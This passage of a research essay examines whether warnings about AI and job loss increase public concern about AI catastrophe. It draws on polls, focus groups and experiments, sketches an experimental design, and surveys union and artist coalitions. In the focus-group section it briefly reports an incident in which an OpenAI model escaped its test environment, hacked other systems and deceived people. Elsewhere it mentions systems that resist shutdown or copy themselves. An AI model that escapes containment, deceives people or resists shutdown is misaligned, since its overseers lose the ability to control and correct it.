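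Only the 2060 date raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' tentative explanation that a distant forecast seemed more credible than an imminent one. But the result doesn't establish that distant dates worry people more. Each group had only about 600 people, and one date can reach significance while another narrowly misses it even if their effects are similar.

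Americans who brushed off a near date in 2024 might also take it more seriously now that AI systems are far more capable. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a British poll from May 2026 in which nearly six in ten people agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

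Zhang similarly found, before ChatGPT existed, that information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences (*No Rage Against the Machines*, 2022). *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) cites this finding alongside a Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues (2022), whose result is more encouraging for campaigners. Participants who read about the risks of new technology did not want more compensation for those who lost out, but they became more supportive of slowing technological change.

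Haslberger and colleagues thought using AI might affect people more than reading about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and required the rest to work without it.

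Using ChatGPT made people 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. It did not make them more likely to expect to lose their jobs, but it did make them more supportive of government retraining. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the users felt safe themselves but expected other people to suffer. This complicates a job-loss appeal, because sympathy for displaced workers went together with less support for restricting AI. But the ChatGPT of 2023 was much weaker than current systems, and somebody who watches a current one do most of their job may feel less positive about it.

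### Where jobs stand among other worries about AI

Polls that ask about each worry separately show a much smaller gap between jobs and loss of control than the forced choice does. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also reports that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls, including Seismic's. But the technology founder's post cites Seismic for a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Both can be right only if they refer to different questions, so neither is a safe basis for claims about a trend.

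Job loss is not always people's biggest worry about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans from August 2025, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, but 77 per cent worried that people could use it to stir up political chaos. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological surveys, compared 16 worries about AI and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked clearly above the rest. In the King's College London poll, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impacts, but the poll did not compare concern about jobs with concern about extinction.

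### How these results fit together

A message can rank first because people already agree with it. If seven in ten people already worry about AI and jobs, most of them will find a warning about jobs convincing, but few people will become worried because of it. A warning about extinction can rank lower and still contain something new to readers, as Wilson's article may have done. An accountant might pick the jobs message over the extinction message every time, be no more worried after reading it, and look for a training course rather than join a protest. Responses like this would be consistent with the Seismic ranking, the focus groups and the experiment by Menon and Zhang.

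Seismic also asked people to compare reasons for acting on AI in general, whereas Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies. Of those policies, a basic income and retraining would not reduce catastrophic risk. Limits on automation come closest to what the campaigners want, but support for them did not rise. The Spanish experiment is one reason not to treat this result as final. Another is a limit of the method that Haslberger and colleagues point out, which is that giving people information often fails to change their behaviour even where real exposure to technology does. Losing a job, or seeing a colleague lose one, might therefore affect people even if reading about job loss in a survey does not.

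Averages also hide differences between audiences. Seismic sorted its European and American respondents into twenty groups by attitude, and recommends two of them as audiences for campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level office jobs and think of AI largely as a threat to their own work. "World Guardians" are more affluent and feel fairly secure in their jobs, but worry about future generations, the climate and the use of AI in war. A leaflet about layoffs would suit the first group much better than the second.

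ControlAI, a three-person campaign group, used warnings about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The extinction argument can evidently move people who have time to hear it and some power to act on it. It would do less for someone like Saskia Bricmont, who already agreed with PauseAI and wanted more voters to support it.

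## Does worry about jobs turn into worry about catastrophe?

Nobody has yet shown that making people more worried about AI and jobs makes them more worried about catastrophe. In the focus groups that came closest to testing this, conservatives who had heard about jobs and other current problems found catastrophe plausible only once they also heard about a real incident. Larger experiments suggest that people can hold several worries about AI at once. That is encouraging for campaigners, but it doesn't show that one worry causes another.

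A message's popularity, such as the high ranking of jobs in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, is poor evidence that it makes people more worried about catastrophe. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He would probably find a leaflet about self-driving trucks convincing, but it might not make him any more afraid that AI will escape human control.

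### Why the two worries go together

An October 2026 poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders found that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many want the government to make protecting the workforce a priority. These figures don't show that one concern leads to the other. If 80 per cent of people hold each of two views, at least 60 per cent must hold both, and 64 per cent would do so even if the views were unrelated.

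People who worried more about one AI risk also tended to worry more about others. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, the full report of Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, gives the correlations between 16 worries about AI among 403 Americans. A correlation of 0 means that two answers have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line. All the correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.48. A single underlying factor, roughly a person's overall level of concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

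Such a pattern has several possible explanations. Fear for jobs might make people fear superintelligence, or the reverse. Distrust of technology companies could produce both fears, and some people choose high numbers on any scale. If distrust is the explanation, a leaflet that made people fear for their jobs without making them more distrustful would not change their fear of superintelligence.

In a small experiment within the same survey, about half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each worry, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence covered a billion cooperating AI systems and the possible end of all life on Earth. Averaged over the 16 worries, the longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. This suggests that people's worries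 about AI can be closely related and still hard to increase.

Trends over time also give some reason for doubt. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Yet most Republicans, like most Democrats, want the government to protect workers from AI. If fear for jobs automatically turned into fear of extinction, conservatives' fear should probably have risen too. This is a weak test, because the figures don't show how much each group's worry about jobs grew over the same years.

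### What the focus groups found

The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The firm expected that a script would have to begin with worries people already had, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk, and then turn to regulation.

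The version that worked began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It moved on to a recent incident, then to future catastrophes caused by people using AI or by AI acting alone, and finished with proposed rules.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

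Opening with jobs and other current problems was therefore not enough to persuade conservatives about catastrophic risk from AI. A model that broke out of its test environment gives Theusch a reason to think that an AI system would disobey its owners, which a self-driving truck does not.

The first round also produced a finding that makes carry-over look less necessary. Participants supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

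- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks;
- AI laboratories would have to report worrying incidents;
- companies would need a way to turn off their AI in a crisis;
- the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips;
- states could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing;
- citizens would have more say over data centres.

Testing, incident reports and an off switch are all meant to reduce catastrophic risk, though none of them would directly save a job or pause AI development. So campaigners might win support for some of the measures they want without first making people afraid of extinction.

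It is less clear how long such support would last. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, although most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Supporters who don't fear catastrophe might drop their support sooner when opponents raise these objections.

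Engagious gives no group sizes, and focus groups are usually small. There was no control group, and because the script raised five current problems together, the passage about jobs may have contributed a great deal or nothing. Engagious also made other changes between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films unprompted. The account of the incident is still the most likely reason for the improvement, but no group heard it without the opening about current problems, so it might have worked just as well alone.

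### Does talk of catastrophe affect worry about present harms?

Much larger experiments have tested the reverse direction. Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract the public from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

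The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, or to a control group that saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. The last column shows which results remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses, which produces some apparent effects by chance.

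| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
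| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Immediate harms, including job losses, remained people's main concern even after they had read about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, uses these results to argue that people should normally assume claims about distraction are false. That seems fair for individuals, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

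The rows about capability are the most interesting for campaigners. On the five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings for immediate harms by about half to two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for catastrophe, although only the February result remained statistically significant after the correction. Concern about catastrophe may therefore spread to present harms. A job-loss appeal needs concern to spread the other way, which is probably harder, because an AI system able to overpower humanity could presumably also do office work, but a system able to do office work could not necessarily overpower humanity.

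One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read headlines about immediate harms, but the main text of the article doesn't report whether those headlines changed beliefs about catastrophe. Another researcher could work this out from the data, which are in a public archive, though the answer would concern immediate harms in general and not jobs alone.

A smaller American experiment gives less reason to expect concern to spread, even from catastrophe to jobs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. But their answers about AI replacing workers, mostly doctors and teachers, were about seven times more likely if their views had not changed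 than if they had. Even the result for loss of control, the subject closest to the texts, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues compared the readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier ones, and asked different questions about loss of control before and after, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Do worries compete?

Talking about jobs could also make people less worried about catastrophe. The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Unveiling the global nexus* also describes a competing hypothesis, *affect generalisation*, which holds that growing fear of one threat may increase concern about another. If worry about jobs carried over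 to catastrophe, that would be an example of affect generalisation.

Concern about climate change fell as economic worries grew during the 2008 recession, which seemed to support the idea of a finite pool of worry. This is an uncomfortable precedent for appeals to fear of job loss, because fear about money appeared to displace fear about a larger, more distant danger.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a stronger test of the hypothesis, and the results gave it little support. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to people's own families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale.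 More people named climate change (55 per cent) than Covid (33 per cent) as the bigger threat to the world.

Attention to climate change fell, even though worry about it did not. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not fall. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

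Neither study rules out competition between worries about AI. Both followed real events, and Evensen and colleagues note that climate protests and wildfires in the same period may have kept concern about climate change up. They also suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. Fear of extinction from AI is newer for most people and might be easier to displace. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites work that found worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts.

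If attention is the limited resource, an appeal about job loss could crowd out discussion of catastrophe without making people less afraid of it. A newspaper that runs one AI story a week and uses it to cover layoffs has no room that week for loss of control of AI, and a minister may spend all of a half-hour meeting on retraining.

### The closest experiments from 2026

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people a message about jobs and then measured their fear of catastrophe. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues came close in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, with a promise to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one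 or none.

Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they gave reasons. But support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies rose slightly after every statement, including the optimistic one, so the warning about jobs probably did not cause that rise. The study measured economic beliefs, demand for policy and support for petitions, but not concern about catastrophe.

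*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event about catastrophic risk that had no message about jobs. The event, at Harvard University, was a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and there was no control group, but the result suggests that discussing catastrophe directly can change newcomers' minds. Campaigners who talk mostly about jobs may be missing some of that effect.

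Testing whether worry about jobs carries over to catastrophe also requires a message that increases worry about jobs. The forecasts that Menon and Zhang gave Americans in 2024 raised it only modestly, and the researchers, quoted by UC Merced, called beliefs about automation "stubborn". Showing people AI doing their own work may be more effective. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

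### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to five groups. Everyone would get two items of equal length, so that no group received more material than another. The jobs item could be a video like those in the Anelli experiment, and the catastrophe item would include a real incident, because the Engagious groups responded to one.

| Group | First item | Second item |
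|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated | Unrelated |
| Jobs only | AI and jobs | Unrelated |
| Catastrophe only | Unrelated | Catastrophe |
| Jobs, then catastrophe | AI and jobs | Catastrophe |
| Children, then catastrophe | AI and children | Catastrophe |

The main outcome would be worry about catastrophe, measured by averaging answers to several five-point questions about extinction and loss of control. The researchers would also measure worry about jobs, because if the jobs item did not raise that worry, the experiment could not test whether it carries over to catastrophe. They would ask people to rank AI catastrophe among other political issues, to see how important they think it is, and ask separately about retraining, licensing and a pause. Participants could sign a real petition at the end. Repeating the questions two weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

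Comparing the jobs-only group with the control group would measure carry-over. The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 1.1 points. Suppose also that the researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The usual formula is then:

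people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 1.1² ÷ (difference)²

| Difference to detect, in points | Where the figure comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Effect of catastrophe headlines on beliefs about catastrophe, February 2024 | 320 |
| 0.18 | Their effect on beliefs about immediate harms, February 2024 | 780 |
| 0.12 | The same effect in June 2024 | 1,760 |
| 0.06 | Half of the June effect | 7,060 |

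A difference of 0.12 is a reasonable target, since a much smaller one would hardly justify building a campaign around jobs. Five groups of 1,760 make 8,800 people, but some would not return for the second survey. If the study kept 67 per cent of its participants, as Evensen and colleagues did over fourteen months, it would need to recruit about 13,100 people, only slightly more than Battiston and colleagues recruited.

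The groups are large enough that a finding of no effect would also be informative. If the jobs-only and control groups had the same average in the first survey, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to +0.07, even with only 1,760 people in each group. Any carry-over from a single message would then have to be very small.

The sample size needed for the petition depends partly on how many people would sign anyway. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 per cent of people said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent signed it on the website. Detecting a rise from 3 to 4 per cent would take about 7,100 people per group. In Social Change Lab's British trial, more than a quarter of participants signed. Groups of 1,760 would be enough to detect a rise from 25 to 30 per cent.

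Results from the other groups would help campaigners decide whether and how to bring up jobs. Suppose the jobs item had no effect by itself, but people who saw it before the catastrophe item became more worried than people who saw only the catastrophe item. Jobs would then be a useful way to open a longer conversation, but a poor subject for a leaflet that doesn't mention catastrophe. If starting with the subject of children worked equally well, campaigners could choose whichever subject their audience cared about more. If the jobs item raised support for licensing or a pause without raising fear of catastrophe, the appeal to jobs could work without carry-over.

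## Which unions and artists have joined, and on what terms?

Several large American unions have backed limits on the most powerful AI, but few have committed much of their own resources to winning them. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, lobbied for a California bill on AI disasters. In 2026 it joined the American Federation of Teachers and an institute of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, in supporting a declaration calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. These unions press hardest for consent, pay and a say in how employers use AI, while the construction unions want more data centres. An alliance with unions can work even if fear of job loss doesn't carry over into concern about catastrophic risk, but it lasts only while each partner gets something from it.

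### The actors' union and SB 1047

SB 1047 dealt with disasters rather than employment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to share their safety plans with California's attorney general and keep a way to shut the models down. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom then had until the end of September to sign or veto it.

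SAG-AFTRA, which had about 160,000 members, wrote to Newsom asking him to sign the bill. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024), the union described the bill's rules on testing for disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It then wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing fake pornography of its members and the theft of their likenesses. It called the bill "a measured first step".

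Like a job-loss appeal, this argument moves from a harm the members already know to a much larger one, but it starts from abuse rather than unemployment. Fake pornography is poor evidence that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, but better evidence that companies release products without preventing foreseeable harms. Someone who believes companies do this has a reason to want compulsory safety measures, whatever they think about the risk of biological weapons.

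More than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians sent a letter of their own on 24 September. They wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction" but no longer were. They thanked Newsom for having just signed two separate bills that protected performers' jobs, and described SB 1047 as "about protecting everyone". The signers included SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. The Los Angeles Times noted that many people in Hollywood feared for their jobs, but the signers don't present SB 1047 as a way to save jobs in any of the passages it quoted from the letter.

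SAG-AFTRA probably joined partly for strategic reasons. The Verge observed that SB 1047 was not designed to address the main concerns of the union or of the women's groups that also wrote to Newsom, but that they seemed to value being part of the coalition. Christian Nunes, the president of one of those groups, the National Organization for Women, saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Other backers included the SEIU, a service workers' union with nearly two million members, and Elon Musk. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. SAG-AFTRA was already fighting technology companies over digital copies of its members, so it had little to lose by opposing them on another bill.

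Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and did so whether or not they were used in risky settings. Less than two weeks earlier, he had visited the union's Los Angeles headquarters to sign the two bills protecting performers. One of them, AB 2602, had passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 1, and Crabtree-Ireland called it "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). Famous performers had publicised SB 1047, the bill that campaigners against catastrophic risk wanted, but Newsom could veto it after already signing a law that was a priority for the performers' union.

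### What creative workers want for themselves

Performers' main worry is the *digital replica*, a computer-generated copy of someone's voice or appearance. SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly over replicas and won a rule requiring studios to get a performer's informed consent before making one and to pay for it. The Writers Guild of America also went on strike that year. Under its contract, a studio cannot make a writer use AI and cannot treat a machine's output as a writer's work.

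Video game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025. Their new contract extended the rules on consent and disclosure to games, and it lets performers suspend their consent to replicas during a strike. That right protects some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove. Without the right, a studio could keep producing new dialogue from a striking actor's replica, and the strike would cost the studio much less.

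California has turned part of this into law. SAG-AFTRA reports that AB 2602 requires informed consent for the use of performers' replicas and that its companion, AB 1836, protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died. In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, which the union welcomed, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*. The union movement also supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress against deepfakes.

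Copyright matters to more people than replicas do. In *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a resolution from its June convention, the AFL-CIO counts more than five million people working in film, television, music and other creative industries. Many of them earn pay, health insurance and pension contributions from the sale and licensing of the works they help create. The federation objects to companies training AI models on those works without consent or compensation.

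Demands for consent and payment still allow AI development to go ahead. An actor who licenses her voice earns income from the technology, and a company with enough money can buy all the rights it needs and then train a more capable model. Payment would not satisfy someone who wants a pause. The two demands are compatible, and SAG-AFTRA has supported both. But if the companies offered performers a generous licence on condition that they stopped supporting limits on frontier models, the union's leaders would have to choose, and they answer to members who need the income.

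PauseAI has also tried to reach artists directly, with little success. One organiser, who spent about a year there thinking about how to recruit people, expected that supporters who joined for any reason would eventually come to worry about extinction, like people who become vegan for the environment and later come to share the moral concern for animals. The organiser found a Facebook group of about 80,000 people called Artists Against Generative AI and persuaded its administrators to share PauseAI's material. By the organiser's account, nobody took it up, and media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser does not know why, and now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does.

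We can't tell from one failed approach whether the message, the messenger or the medium was at fault. A post in a large Facebook group may reach only a small fraction of the members. The requests also differed. Supporters of SB 1047 asked Hollywood performers to sign a letter about a bill that needed one more signature, whereas PauseAI asked artists to take an interest in a campaign against future models. The artists' complaint was about existing image generators, which a pause on training would leave in use. A union's leaders can also declare the support of 160,000 members for a bill in one letter, while the administrators of a Facebook group can only pass a message on.

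The union's method also has a weakness. Its letter records what its leaders decided, but is little evidence of how many actors worry about biological weapons.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broadest formal alliance so far formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 33 principles published on 4 March. The coalition wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's launch announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). By late 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed it. Supporters included SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and evangelical leaders. The individuals included Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate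 Ralph Nader and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

The preamble uses the phrase "race to replace" to connect work with loss of control. It describes AI replacing people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles", while power becomes concentrated in unaccountable institutions and their machines. This is close to the idea of gradual disempowerment, but the preamble omits the argument about taxes and strikes that Kulveit and colleagues use to support it.

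The principles are much more specific about superintelligence than about work. The signatories want a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. They also want powerful systems to have an off switch, and oppose designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development unless it was obvious that people could control them.

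On work, the signatories ask that society share AI's benefits broadly and that decisions about its role in transforming work have democratic support. They do not mention wages, retraining, layoffs or collective bargaining. Adopting all 33 principles would not give an office worker the right to notice before a chatbot took over the job.

In a supplemental statement published with the Declaration, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute wrote that it "supports the spirit of" the principles. It affirmed the five headings they appear under, from keeping humans in charge to making companies accountable, but didn't mention superintelligence. It added that work is "an essential element of human dignity" and must be central to AI policy, and listed eight policies of its own, beginning with stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining.

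The institute's wording lets it say later that it never endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence. The union institute also disagrees with the Future of Life Institute about what AI can do. Campaigners against catastrophic risk are worried because they expect AI companies to succeed, whereas the union institute wants policymakers to recognise the technology's limits and writes that AI does not replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. The AFL-CIO used stronger language in June, accusing technology billionaires of promoting "false, utopian visions" based on technologies that are often "fundamentally flawed".

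People who disagree about superintelligence can still sign the same text. One supporter may oppose it because it would be too powerful to control, and another because the money and political favours spent pursuing it harm workers now. The disagreement would matter more if unions had to give something up. A union leader who thinks superintelligence is mostly a sales pitch has little reason to sacrifice a committee seat or a clause in a labour bill to prevent it.

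The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* likewise notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the paper that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". That is true of the Declaration's general principles, but it is less clear that the four would agree on which of the 33 to put into law first.

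### Two events with Bernie Sanders

Union leaders have also appeared at events about AI, though what they said there is often more informative than their attendance. In April 2026 Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held a press conference with the heads of several unions. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* lists Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers (UAW), Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, the other large teachers' union.

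Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". Fain compared AI with the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, which many people blame for the loss of American factory jobs, and spoke of its "false promises of shared prosperity". According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, he has also pressed for a 32-hour working week and said that the working class must get its fair share of the profits. These demands would still make sense if AI became very capable, and might even depend on it, since workers can share AI's profits only if there are some, and a shorter week at full pay is easier to win from a company that AI has made richer.

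Weingarten came closest to talking about loss of control. She wanted Congress and the administration to keep people "in charge of society" rather than robots or chatbots. The Future of Life Institute uses similar words about systems that people can no longer shut down. At the press conference, however, she and Pringle also criticised the First Lady, Melania Trump, who had appeared beside a humanoid robot and suggested that such machines might eventually teach. Pringle answered that AI robots cannot replace human teachers. "Humans in charge" is a good slogan for an alliance because teachers and AI researchers can both use it sincerely, even though they may have very different machines in mind.

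The union leaders' presence alongside Sanders did not always mean they supported the national data centre moratorium he was campaigning for. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Weingarten said over the summer that her union does not support a national moratorium, although she had appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled a bill to impose one.

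The Future of Life Institute brought together a wider group at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington on 15 September 2026 meant to persuade Congress to act faster (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026). The speakers included Sanders and Bannon, religious leaders of various denominations, parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Gordon-Levitt had also signed the SB 1047 letter two years earlier. Combs (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to join AI event in Washington*, expected labour leaders to take part as well.

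Appearing with the political right exposes union leaders to criticism. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Shuler and Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The site belongs to a small Trotskyist party that is hostile to union leaders in general, so its criticism is weak evidence of what ordinary members think. But union leaders who join an alliance that includes Bannon do give their critics something to use against them, and they have to show members what they got in return.

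In the week of the Assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to shield households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. Concern about losing control of AI had not produced a bill that was ready for a vote. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI because he thought that China would overtake the United States.

### Data centres and the building trades

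Construction unions have the most to lose from any limit on AI's physical growth. Mills Rodrigo reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record 6.5 billion dollars in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential building. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June was nearly 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. Electricians and plumbers earn good hourly wages but cannot count on steady work, so a long run of large projects can change their lives.

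Construction unions' dependence on data centres is heaviest in a few places. An apprentice electrician in Columbus, Ohio, using the pseudonym Sandra Boyd, says in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) that data centres make up 60 per cent of her union branch's work. Nationally, they are still a small share of union construction.

AI companies have built on this common interest. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 to train workers. In April it announced a labour agreement for a campus in Michigan that Oracle and OpenAI are building for their Stargate project. It also has agreements with Meta and the investment company BlackRock. According to Labor Notes, the companies fund apprenticeships and hire more union members under these agreements.

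Some of these partnerships are openly political. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that unions including the electricians and plumbers formed an alliance with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centres. Union members now attend council meetings, whereas the companies once had to send lobbyists. Pennsylvania state senator Katie Muth said in Fortune (2026) that she struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for regulating data centres because a weaker bill had union backing. At a meeting in Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row with signs that read "vote yes for union jobs".

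In a *New York Times* article in August 2026, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, near Washington, called data centres the best opportunity for blue-collar workers in generations. He argued that if unions "reflexively say no", the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker. His local has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

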